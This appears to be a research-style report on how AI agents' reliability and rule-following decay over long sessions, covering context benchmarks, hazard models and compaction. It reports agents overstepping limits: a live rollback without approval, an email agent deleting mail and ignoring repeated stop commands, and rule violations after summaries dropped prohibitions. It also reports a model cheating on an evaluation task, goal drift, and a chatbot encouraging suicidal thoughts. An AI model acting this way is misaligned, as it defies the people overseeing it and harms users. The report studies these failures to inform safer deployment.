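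A high score on MRCR doesn't show how well a model would do on NoLiMa either, because the request in MRCR describes the kind of text to find, whereas NoLiMa requires the model to make an association that the text never states. In GraphWalks, another test run at a million tokens, the model reads a list of connections between points and has to trace routes through them. On one version, a search outwards from a starting point, GPT-5.5 scored 45.4% and Opus 4.6 about 40%. But the network grows with the input, which makes the task itself harder, so a score at one length can't show how much of the difficulty comes from length alone. CodingFleet also lists needle tests at a million tokens, which it credits to Digital Applied. GPT-5.5 scored 96% with one needle and 74% with eight, and Opus 4.7 scored 89% and 56%. These secondhand figures deserve less weight, but they suggest that accuracy at a given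 length depends heavily on the task.

Small models still show the old decline. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 30.6% on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000. The paper's method changes how a model represents the positions of tokens, depending on the question. It raised the score of a slightly larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000, but the model still lost about half its accuracy between the two lengths. A company that runs a small model to save money can't assume it will handle long contexts as well as a large one.

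### The advertised window and the effective one

A model's effective length, as opposed to its advertised context window, is the longest input at which it still reaches a chosen accuracy. NoLiMa sets that threshold at 85% of the model's score on short texts.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 has an advertised window of a million tokens. It scored 97.0% on short texts, so its threshold is 85% of that, or about 82.5%. It scored 84.9% at 16,000 tokens and 79.8% at 32,000, so by this definition its effective length is 16,000 tokens, or 1.6% of the advertised window. Lowering the threshold to 80% of the short-text score, or 77.6%, would at least double the effective length, to 32,000 tokens or more.

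The way a harness uses the model can change its effective length even more. When Du and colleagues padded school maths problems with 3,750 tokens of essays, the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, fell from 70.6% to 49.3%. Under NoLiMa's rule, its effective length on this task would be less than 3,750 tokens. They then had the model recite the relevant information first and solve the problem from the recitation alone. With this method, accuracy without padding was 76.2%, which sets the threshold at 64.8%. The model still scored 66.7% with 26,250 tokens of padding, so its effective length had grown at least sevenfold.

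Du and colleagues compare this method to opening a new chat. For an agent, this would be a reset with saved notes. The restart clearly helped here because the model could copy out everything it needed before the long text was removed. The method raised GPT-4o's scores on harder retrieval questions by no more than 4 points, partly because length had lowered its scores less to begin with. An agent on a long job has a harder task than either model, because it must decide what to save before it knows what it will need.

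### From reading a text to acting on one

Most of these tests give a model a finished text and ask one question about it. An agent writes much of its own context and can often check the facts. If it loses track of a setting on line 40 of a file, it can open the file again, but only if it notices that it needs to check. When it does, some retrieval errors are less serious for an agent than for a model in a needle test.

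On the other hand, an agent's context may contain more near-duplicates than the average haystack. After eight edits to the same file, the context can include eight versions, of which only the last is correct. This resembles MRCR, except that the agent must work out that it needs the eighth version. The context also contains failed attempts, like the early answers in Laban and Hayashi's conversations. A good MRCR score is therefore useful evidence that an agent can find the right version, but little evidence of whether it will abandon a bad plan.

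Context length and the number of steps also rise together in a normal run, so poor performance in a long run does not prove that context length was the cause. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that shortening the context made success decline faster as tasks got longer.

If fill causes an agent's performance to decline, the performance should recover each time the agent compacts its context. In the invented overnight run, which compacts every 94 steps, or about every 47 minutes, risk from fill alone would rise until each compaction, drop, and rise again, with the same peaks at midnight as at four in the morning. If errors kept increasing from one cycle to the next, something else would have to be responsible, such as information lost in the summaries.

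The company's 20-minute test stopped at 80,000 tokens, but more than half of the overnight steps take place with more than that in the context. A 47-minute test would cover every level of fill the agent reaches, so the company wouldn't need a ten-hour test to close this gap. To measure the effect of fill sooner, it could start a short test with 140,000 tokens from an earlier run already in the context.

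### Is there a safe percentage?

The published results do not support any one percentage of the context window as a stopping point. GPT-4.1 fell below NoLiMa's threshold somewhere between 1.6% and 3.2% of its window. At about 26% fill, Opus 4.6 scored 91.9% on MRCR and Opus 4.7 scored 59.2%, although both accept a million tokens. Astra scored 96.3% on inputs that filled between half and all of its window. A rule such as "stop at 80% full" would take effect far too late for some of these models and might stop Astra unnecessarily.

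A limit set as a percentage of the window, unlike one set in tokens, also changes when the developer changes the window size. If a company offers the same model with a window of a million tokens instead of 200,000, a 50% limit rises from 100,000 tokens to 500,000, even if the model is no better at using a long context.

Rules of thumb from practice are not much better supported. Lee and Rondinelli (2026), in *Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?*, ran an agent based on Claude Opus 5 and wrote that performance often got worse once its file of standing instructions passed about 150,000 characters. At four characters per token, that is around 37,500 tokens, less than 4% of the model's window. This is their practical experience, not an experimental result, and it concerns the length of the instructions, not of the whole context. Long instructions may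 be harder to follow than a log of the same length that the agent can mostly ignore. Developers might also copy Anthropic's default of starting compaction at 150,000 tokens, but a default can reflect cost as much as accuracy.

A company that wants to limit how full an agent's context gets would do better to measure its own limit. It could take tasks that the agent completes reliably with a nearly empty context, repeat them after adding 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 tokens from the agent's own logs, and set the limit below the length at which accuracy falls too far. The added text should include old versions of files and failed attempts, because padding with blank spaces or essays would probably make the agent look better than it is. The company would have to repeat the test with each new model, since Opus 4.7 got better at coding but worse at finding the right text.

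## Do more steps make an agent worse, or only give it more chances to fail?

Most of the evidence on whether agents get worse during a run, or only accumulate chances to fail, consists of success rates on tasks of different lengths. These rates can't show which is happening, because long tasks differ from short ones in more than length. Experiments that score every step are more informative. In the best of them, ordinary language models became less accurate after making mistakes, while models trained to reason before answering did not.

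### The constant-hazard model

If an agent gets each step right with probability r, regardless of what happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the job, its chance of completing H steps is r^H. For the invented overnight agent, r is 0.999, which gives it a 30% chance of completing all 1,200 steps. Small gains in r allow much longer jobs. The chance of success falls to 50% after ln 0.5 / ln r steps, which is about 69 when r is 0.99 and 693 when r is 0.999.

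The model can also measure job length in minutes instead of steps. If T50 is the job length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a job of length t is 2^(−t/T50). The longest job it can do with a success rate of at least p is therefore T50 × log2(1/p).

| Required success rate | Longest job, as a share of T50 | Longest job if T50 is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 12 h |
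| 80% | 0.32 | 3 h 52 min |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1 h 49 min |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 10 min |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 1 min |

If an agent completes 12-hour jobs half the time, a company that tolerates one failure in a hundred can therefore trust it only with jobs of up to about ten minutes. This holds even if the agent doesn't get worse as a job goes on.

### When a restart helps

The same formula shows why restarting doesn't improve the chance of success under a constant hazard. If a job of length t is split into n equal sessions, each session succeeds with probability 2^(−t/(n × T50)). Multiplying the n probabilities gives 2^(−t/T50), the same as for a single session.

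Engineers often model a changing hazard with the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of surviving to time t is exp(−(t/s)^k). Here s sets the time scale, and the hazard is constant if k is 1, rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. If every reset returns the hazard to its starting level, splitting the job into n equal sessions multiplies the exponent by n^(1−k). The table applies this to the overnight run, with s chosen for each k so that the unbroken run succeeds 30% of the time.

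| Hazard during a session | One session of 1,200 steps | Three sessions of 400 | Thirty sessions of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.6) | 30% | 16% | 1% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Rises (k = 1.5) | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Rises faster (k = 2) | 30% | 67% | 96% |

The same thirty sessions could make success nearly certain or nearly impossible, depending on k. The hazard might fall if the main danger is misunderstanding the job at the beginning, in which case every reset would make the agent take that risk again. The table also assumes that resets add no steps. If the agent needed five extra steps after each of the 29 resets to work out where it had left off, success under a constant hazard would drop from 30% to 26%.

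### Ord's half-life

The best-known data on task length come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on the same kind of work. For each agent, they fitted a curve of success against human time to estimate its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes.

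The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that a constant chance of failure per unit of task length would produce much the same pattern. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he drew exponential curves through the results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's curves, with one parameter instead of two. The 50% horizon would then be the agent's half-life. His model puts the 80% horizon at 0.32 of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio was 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise.

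Ord's explanation was that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. This is why an agent that can do one day's work may not be able to do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, because doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord also inferred that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, since if they were, one failed subtask would not fail the whole task.

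People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. At a constant hazard, their success rate on 12-hour tasks would be under 1%, yet it was still above 20%. This may be because people are better at correcting their own mistakes. But the human curve also pools people of different abilities, and Ord pointed out that a mixture of exponential curves declines more slowly than a single one. He presented the argument as suggestive and did not formally compare the fits.

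### A time horizon is not a running time

The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon are the time a skilled person would need for a task, not the time an agent can be left alone. Agents are typically several times faster on tasks that they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which does not give their running times because these depend on the provider and the set-up. Confusing the two is the first common misreading listed in a note by one of the study's main authors (METR, 2026).

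The horizon also leaves out much of what accumulates in a session. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent that solved them all in one session could fill its context many times over, but the task length would still be one hour. A pass rate doesn't show when a failed attempt went wrong or whether the mistake did any damage.

The measurement is also less reliable for recent models. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

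METR released another update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks can extend the range of the horizon, but the horizon still doesn't measure how long an agent has been running.

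### Easy and hard tasks in one average

The half-life model, which assumes a constant hazard, fitted Claude Opus 4.5 badly. On the original suite, METR estimated Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant hazard would put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes. The 50% estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, but even the bottom of that range predicts an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. Other models deviated in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard makes them about three times shorter.

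A mix of easy and hard tasks is enough to produce such a gap. Suppose a hypothetical agent has a half-life of ten hours on 70% of tasks and only 20 minutes on the other 30%, which involve something it is bad at. The hazard is constant within each task, so the agent never gets better or worse as it works. On tasks of 27 minutes, it succeeds at 97% of the easy kind and 39% of the hard kind, or 80% overall. On tasks of 289 minutes, it succeeds at 72% of the easy kind and almost none of the hard kind, or 50% overall. Those two task lengths are METR's 80% and 50% time horizons for Opus 4.5.

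Real tasks do differ this much. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, never succeeded at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task had the same 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would succeed in all six runs on fewer than 2% of them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has similar figures for the company's own research. In October 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, which would have reduced 46% to 21%, so success fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. But the agents' success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code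 for running finished models, so tasks that take a person a similar amount of time can have very different odds of success.

METR's method also accounts for some of the gap. It reads both horizons off one curve with two parameters instead of measuring the 80% horizon separately. If an agent improves on very long tasks, the curve can flatten, which lowers the agent's 80% horizon even if it does no worse on short tasks.

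### Fits with a changing hazard

Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found that the shape parameter k was below 1 for every model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for people. He took this to mean that agents don't accumulate errors and get better as a task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the result in February 2026 and dropped his assumption of a constant hazard rate.

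The change matters most for high reliability. With k at 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of 37 seconds instead of ten minutes. But the data don't establish this either. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted seven of 14 models better and METR's curve fitted the other seven better, and Ord notes that the two curves' estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20. METR says that measuring that horizon properly would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. Its original suite had 170 in total.

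If the hazard really fell during a task, restarting an agent would do harm, as in the first row of the restart table. The curve can't show whether it does, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve without any task becoming safer. Treated as a single process, the invented mix has a hazard that falls from 1.1% per minute at the start to 0.14% after two hours, because by then the agent has failed at most of the hard tasks and the average reflects the easy ones. Ord had raised this possibility himself in a footnote in 2025.

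Zhao (2026) proved the footnote's point in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If an agent's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, METR's curve could come entirely from tasks that each have a constant hazard. For Opus 4.5 the ratio is about a tenth, which meets this condition. The same curve could also come from tasks that each have a rising hazard, and more data of this kind could not rule that out. Hamilton's k below 1 is therefore compatible with agents that become more likely to fail at each step as a task goes on.

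Zhao then examined repeated runs of the same task. Under a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally hard two-hour task, so the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted by one doubling of task length. If the hazard rises within a task, the shift is smaller. For k = 2, it is half a doubling, because doubling the length multiplies the accumulated risk by four.

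For all five leading models in METR's older data, the shift was clearly less than one doubling, which points to a rising hazard. This held when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, so that a shared technical fault could not make two runs' results match. In the newer data, it held for three of the five leading models that allowed this comparison. But when Zhao kept only the tasks whose human times came from people doing them, the result disappeared for all ten leading models. None of the main analyses found a clearly falling hazard.

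I would be reading too much into agreement between runs if it came only from ageing, but it has a more ordinary source.

Every run ends the same way when a task is plainly within a model's ability or plainly beyond it, as with two thirds of GPT-5's tasks. Zhao acknowledges that difficulty may simply grow faster than the time a task takes a human, since a two-hour task is not just two one-hour tasks in a row. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and code. Its argument that nobody has shown agents improving during a task is good, but its argument that they get worse is much weaker.

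### When the context contains the model's own errors

Scoring each step of a single task avoids comparing different tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, they named words, and the model had to add the corresponding numbers to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and every turn required the same kind of work. The researchers judged each update against the model's own previous total, so an early mistake did not make later correct additions count as errors.

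Accuracy per turn fell as the run went on, even in models that made almost no mistakes at the start. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' history with artificial ones containing different numbers of wrong answers. With an error-free history, accuracy late in the run was still somewhat lower than at the start, which they attributed to the length of the context. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models lost less accuracy as the context grew, but their size did not protect them from the effect of earlier errors.

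This is ageing, and of a kind that a reset can cure if the saved notes leave the mistakes out.

Models that reason before they answer did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy late in the run hardly depended on how many earlier answers were wrong, plausibly because they work out each answer afresh instead of continuing the pattern of earlier ones. They could also carry out many more steps in a single turn, more than 1,000 in GPT-5's case. Most leading agents now run on such models, so a limit justified by self-conditioning alone may already be out of date.

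The task was unusually forgiving, though, because a wrong total at turn 40 does not make the addition at turn 41 any harder. A coding agent that has misdiagnosed a bug may spend the next hundred steps reasoning carefully from that mistake. The experiment didn't test errors that carry forward like this, so it can't show how well a reasoning model would notice one.

### Step count against context length

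In a study published in September 2026, Mittal tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of the amount of text, using 10,664 runs by nine models. Three of the four kinds of task involved a stream of small operations: updating account balances, following a variable through reassignments, and editing a short string. In the fourth, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool that revealed one link at a time.

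Across the longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal describes this as a rising hazard, but a hazard rate covers only runs that have not yet failed, and these averages include runs that had already gone wrong. Mittal also reports that agents rarely recovered from an error, so accuracy would fall even if the hazard were constant. If an agent had a 3% chance of going wrong at each of 30 steps and never recovered, its average accuracy would fall from 85% over the first ten steps to 46% over the last ten, a larger drop than Mittal found.

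The hidden chain is a better test because all chains of the same length are about equally hard. If the chance of failure is the same at each link, the success rate on a chain of 16 links should be the square of the rate on a chain of eight.

| Model | Success at 8 links | Predicted at 16 links | Measured at 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 75% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 44% | 0% |
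| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 44% | 27% |

These three did best at eight links, and their success rates then fell more than a constant hazard predicts, the first two by a wide margin. Success on OpenAI's research tasks fell less than predicted, as one would expect if those tasks vary in difficulty and the chains don't. The steep fall on the chains need not come from gradual deterioration, because an agent that tends to stop after about ten tool calls would also pass at eight links and fail at 16. The results also seem to rest on only 15 attempts at each length, since every rate is a multiple of one fifteenth. One weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, even improved from 13% to 33%.

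For the other three kinds of task, Mittal compared three ways of presenting the same operations. In the natural version, the operations arrived one per turn and the full history stayed in the context. In the compressed version, they also arrived one per turn, but the model received only a summary of the current state and a window of recent turns. In the padded version, they all arrived in a single turn. Each doubling of the number of operations cut the odds of success by about 36% in the natural version, 50% in the compressed one and 33% in the padded one. The difference between the natural and padded versions could be due to chance.

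Mittal concludes that step count, not context length, causes the decline, and warns developers against shortening the context to save money. The warning is reasonable, but the conclusion goes too far. Shortening the context also removed information, including the model's earlier reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. The runs had at most 32 operations, presumably far too few to reach the tens of thousands of tokens at which other researchers saw accuracy fall. The padded version also declined just as fast within a single turn, so the decline seems to depend on how many operations rely on one another, regardless of how many steps the agent takes to do them.

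Some of the paper's numbers don't agree. Mittal writes that eight of the nine models were at or near the ceiling on chains of two links, but the table shows seven. Mittal also uses a mean reliability of 0.61 per step to project a success rate of 42% on tasks of eight steps and 24% on tasks of a hundred. But 0.61^8 is about 0.02, and 0.61^100 is effectively zero. Succeeding 42% of the time over eight steps would require a reliability of about 0.90 per step, and 24% over a hundred steps would require 0.986. Averaging separate projections for weak and strong models could produce such a slow decline, but the paper does not say it did this, so its projections are no basis for a limit.

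The models also limit how far a company can apply the study's findings today. They include GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and one with only 1.2 billion parameters, and none is a leading model of 2026.

### Testing one agent for ageing

Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks. A company can still test whether its agent gets worse during long sessions on the company's own work. It could give the agent a routine job of about 40 steps at the start of a session, and again after 400 steps of other work. Equal success rates would suggest that more steps only give the agent more chances to fail, in which case resets would not help. If the agent did worse after 400 steps, the company could run the job a third time with an empty context but with the files left by the long session. If the agent then did as well as it had at the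 start, the problem would be in the context. If it didn't, the files would be the first thing to check.

This comparison is difficult because it requires many runs. The company would need about 550 runs at the start of a session and another 550 after 400 steps to detect, by the usual statistical standards, a doubling of the hypothetical agent's failure rate on a 40-step job from 4% to 8%. It would need far fewer if it also counted frequent minor errors, such as malformed tool calls, but these may not rise at the same rate as serious errors.

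## Do an agent's instructions survive a long session?

An agent can work as competently at step 1,000 as at step 10 and still break a rule that it followed at the start. Suppose a company's first message tells its overnight agent to leave the live database alone until someone approves the change. Hours later, that rule may still be in the context but influence the agent less than everything that came after it, or compaction may have removed it. The first problem varies a lot between models, and some recent ones resist it well. The second can affect even a model that never breaks a rule it can see, but it is easier to prevent.

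### When the goal is still in the context

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift, an agent's departure from its original goal as it continues to act. They had a model manage a fictional fund with a set goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each simulated quarter, the agent received news and emails and then traded shares. Some messages argued for a competing goal, such as profit, but none directly told the agent to change its goal.

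The drift score measures how far the portion of its budget that the agent put into stocks that fit its goal fell below the portion in an undisturbed run. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2, and the maximum is 1. The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and the messages argued for lower emissions, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was lower emissions and the messages argued for profit.

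Much of this drift disappeared when the researchers told the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal. Some of the original drift may therefore have been a reasonable compromise between the two goals. A human manager whose instructions say "maximise profits" might also buy cleaner companies if enough investors asked.

In a harder version of the test, the agent pursued the other goal first, for up to 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, and then had to return to its main goal. All four models drifted more after a longer first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs. The models were generally worse at selling the shares they had bought in the first phase than at choosing new ones. A monitor that checks only for forbidden actions would miss this failure to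 sell, because it is an omission.

The researchers tested whether distance from the instructions caused the drift by replacing the first phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so the number of tokens could not explain it. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of such replies. They concluded that the agents were mainly imitating their own earlier behaviour, although they called this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The scoring also weakens the evidence, because an agent that copied the random strings could not use its tools, and this counted as maximum drift even though the agent had not adopted another goal.

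The filler test is more convincing, and it fits the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in their addition task, where wrong answers in the history led to more wrong answers. But a single repeated token is also about the easiest text to ignore, and *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) attributes a similar loss to the amount of text. It found that prohibitions, such as a ban on bullet points, weakened as a conversation went on, while instructions to include something in every reply held up better. Each time an agent follows an instruction to include something, its reply gives it a fresh example to copy. Obeying a ban leaves no such example, and by turn 25 a ban from turn 2 has to compete with 23 turns of other text.

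Gamage considers diluted attention the main reason that prohibitions weaken, but could not determine whether the agent's own examples help it keep following the other instructions. If distance is the problem, repeating the rule near the end of the context should make it effective again. If the agent is copying its own bad behaviour, a reset is more likely to work, because that behaviour would still influence the agent after the rule was repeated.

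### Inheriting another agent's drift

Newer models did much better in the same trading simulation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models or variants, mostly from 2025. All except GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift during 30 quarters of pressure to abandon the profit goal.

The researchers then had GPT-4o mini run the first 30 quarters, during which it drifted from its goal, and gave its history to the other models to continue. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal perfectly on their own, now drifted further from it. Versions that reason before answering resisted drift better, but the reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal and still failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a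 longer version where the goal changed partway through. In that version, the other models put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

This ageing depends on what the history contains. A model can be as reliable after 30 good quarters as at the start, and much less reliable after 30 bad ones. The effect also matters to a company that saves money by starting a job with a cheap model and switching to a better one when the job gets difficult. The better model may have passed every test with an empty context, but it takes over a context full of the cheaper model's decisions. Starting it in a new session, with the original instructions and a checked list of the work done, would avoid most of this risk.

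Changing an agent's instructions mid-session can fail for the same reason. Menon and colleagues ran each model for 15 quarters with the profit goal, then edited its standing instructions to call for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Claude's reasoning version did so in most cases.

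The handover experiment used a single GPT-4o mini history and ten runs for each model. The researchers also tried a simulated emergency room and found that the effect depended heavily on the setting. Even GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the instructions said explicitly that the goal applied to existing shares as well as new money. The experiments show that a model can inherit drift, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens in the coding agents of late 2026.

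### Safety training in long conversations

Rules that a model learned in training, and that appear nowhere in its context, can also weaken during a long session. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might direct a user to a suicide hotline at the first mention of suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI did not give a failure rate or explain the mechanism.

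Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update had reduced undesirable responses by 65 to 80%. The company also said the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder. It later added short safety summaries that carry signs of risk forward. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, these summaries improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and 52% in cases involving harm to others. All these figures come from the company's own tests, but they suggest that the weakness of 2025 was at least partly fixable.

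*The Assistant Axis* (2026) also describes a way to observe such a change inside a model. It compares the internal activity of several open models when they play different characters with their activity as the default helpful assistant. The average difference gives a direction, the Assistant Axis, which shows how far a model has moved from its usual character. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from its assistant character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Limiting the model's activity along the axis reduced the problem.

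The researchers call this persona drift, and *The Assistant Axis* reports that movement along the axis predicts it. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, proposes monitoring the axis to catch drift early. This would track drift more directly than session length does. But it requires access to the model's internal activity, which a company renting a model through an interface normally doesn't have.

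The subject of the conversation may matter more than its length. According to a secondhand account of the research in Blockchain News, therapy-like discussions and debates about the nature of AI caused persona drift, but coding conversations did not. If the account is right, persona drift is a stronger reason to limit a companion chatbot's sessions than a coding agent's.

### How a summary loses a prohibition

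Compaction can easily remove a rule entirely, as a test in *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows. An agent had to inspect a failed software release and prepare to restore the previous version, but its instructions told it not to carry out the rollback itself. If a trial run failed, it was to report the problem and wait for the person in charge of the release.

The trial run failed. The harness then replaced the agent's context with a summary. The summary accurately included the objective, the trial's failure and the statement that "a direct rollback target is available", but it left out the prohibition and the need to wait. On its next turn, the agent rolled back the live system. When the summary included both rules, the same model asked the release owner for permission.

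A summary written for continuing a task can easily omit prohibitions, because it naturally covers what the agent has done and what remains. Anthropic's default compaction prompt, for example, has no instruction to include them. The agent may have obeyed a prohibition for hours without any event that belongs in the summary, and the task makes sense without it.

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, believes this happened to her in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to delete or archive and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote in a post that Willison quotes.

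The agent started deleting and archiving hundreds of emails. Screenshots that Willison describes show Yue telling it three times to stop, at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m., while it carried on. According to the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page, she had to shut it down from the computer it was running on.

This explanation comes from Yue herself, and she was not sure it was complete. In a follow-up that appears in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one. The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages, which presumably arrived after the compaction. But if she is right about the main cause, her weeks of testing could not have revealed the problem, because the test inbox was too small to trigger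 compaction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with an agent based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, it received a message that told it to continue but didn't approve any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The compaction summary had kept the user's condition in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the condition was missing (37%).

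When the first message after compaction repeated the condition to wait for approval, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In Wang and colleagues' example, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. The reminder then contradicted the rest of the context, and some agents followed the summary.

### How often compaction causes violations

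*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company and a spending limit of $100. In each session, the agent was given a rule, did some harmless work, and was then asked to do something that would break the rule. With the rule in the context, no model complied. After one compaction, the models complied in 30% of sessions, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

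For five of the models, Chen had another model check whether the summaries kept the rule. These five broke the rule in 0% of sessions where the summary kept it and 38% of sessions where it did not. Length alone does not explain the difference, because GLM-5.1 obeyed the rule in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens, broke it in 60% of sessions with a summary that omitted it, and obeyed it again once Chen put it back.

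After compaction, violations of company-specific rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with six points for general safety norms such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Training already discourages a model from leaking private data, but it doesn't teach the model that a particular company's reports must go through a particular channel. Safety tests that cover only widely recognised harms would therefore miss most of the increase.

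The compaction method mattered too. Agents violated the rule in 38% of sessions when compaction kept only the most recent text, 36% when it summarised in several layers, and 26% when it produced an ordinary summary. There were no violations when it kept the oldest turn along with the newest ones, because the rule was in the oldest turn. This method would not protect a rule that the user adds halfway through a session.

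Chen also varied which model wrote the summary and which acted on it, running 15 sessions for each combination and using only company-specific rules. The table gives the share of sessions with a violation.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

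GLM looks safe when it writes its own summaries, but not when it works from another model's. Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, determines the outcome. That is mostly right, although Claude violated the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. A company that approves an agent should therefore also specify which model writes its summaries and with what prompt.

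Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so the 30% is not an estimate for agents in everyday use. The violation rate was 7% when summaries could use up to 300 words and 28% when they could use 15. But violations also occurred with existing software for managing context. DeepSeek violated the rule in 19 of 20 sessions using a summariser from the LangMem library, and in all 20 using a component of Microsoft's AutoGen that drops the oldest messages.

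Ying and colleagues separated the effect of compaction itself from the effect of losing the rules. Five models given the same tasks took an unauthorised action in 0% of runs with the full context, 0% with a summary that kept the rules, and 87% with a summary that omitted them. The researchers chose four kinds of task in which agents had already proved likely to break the rules. Across all ten kinds in their larger experiment, the rate was 62%. They also removed the rules on purpose, so the 87% measures what can happen once a rule is missing, not how often compaction removes one.

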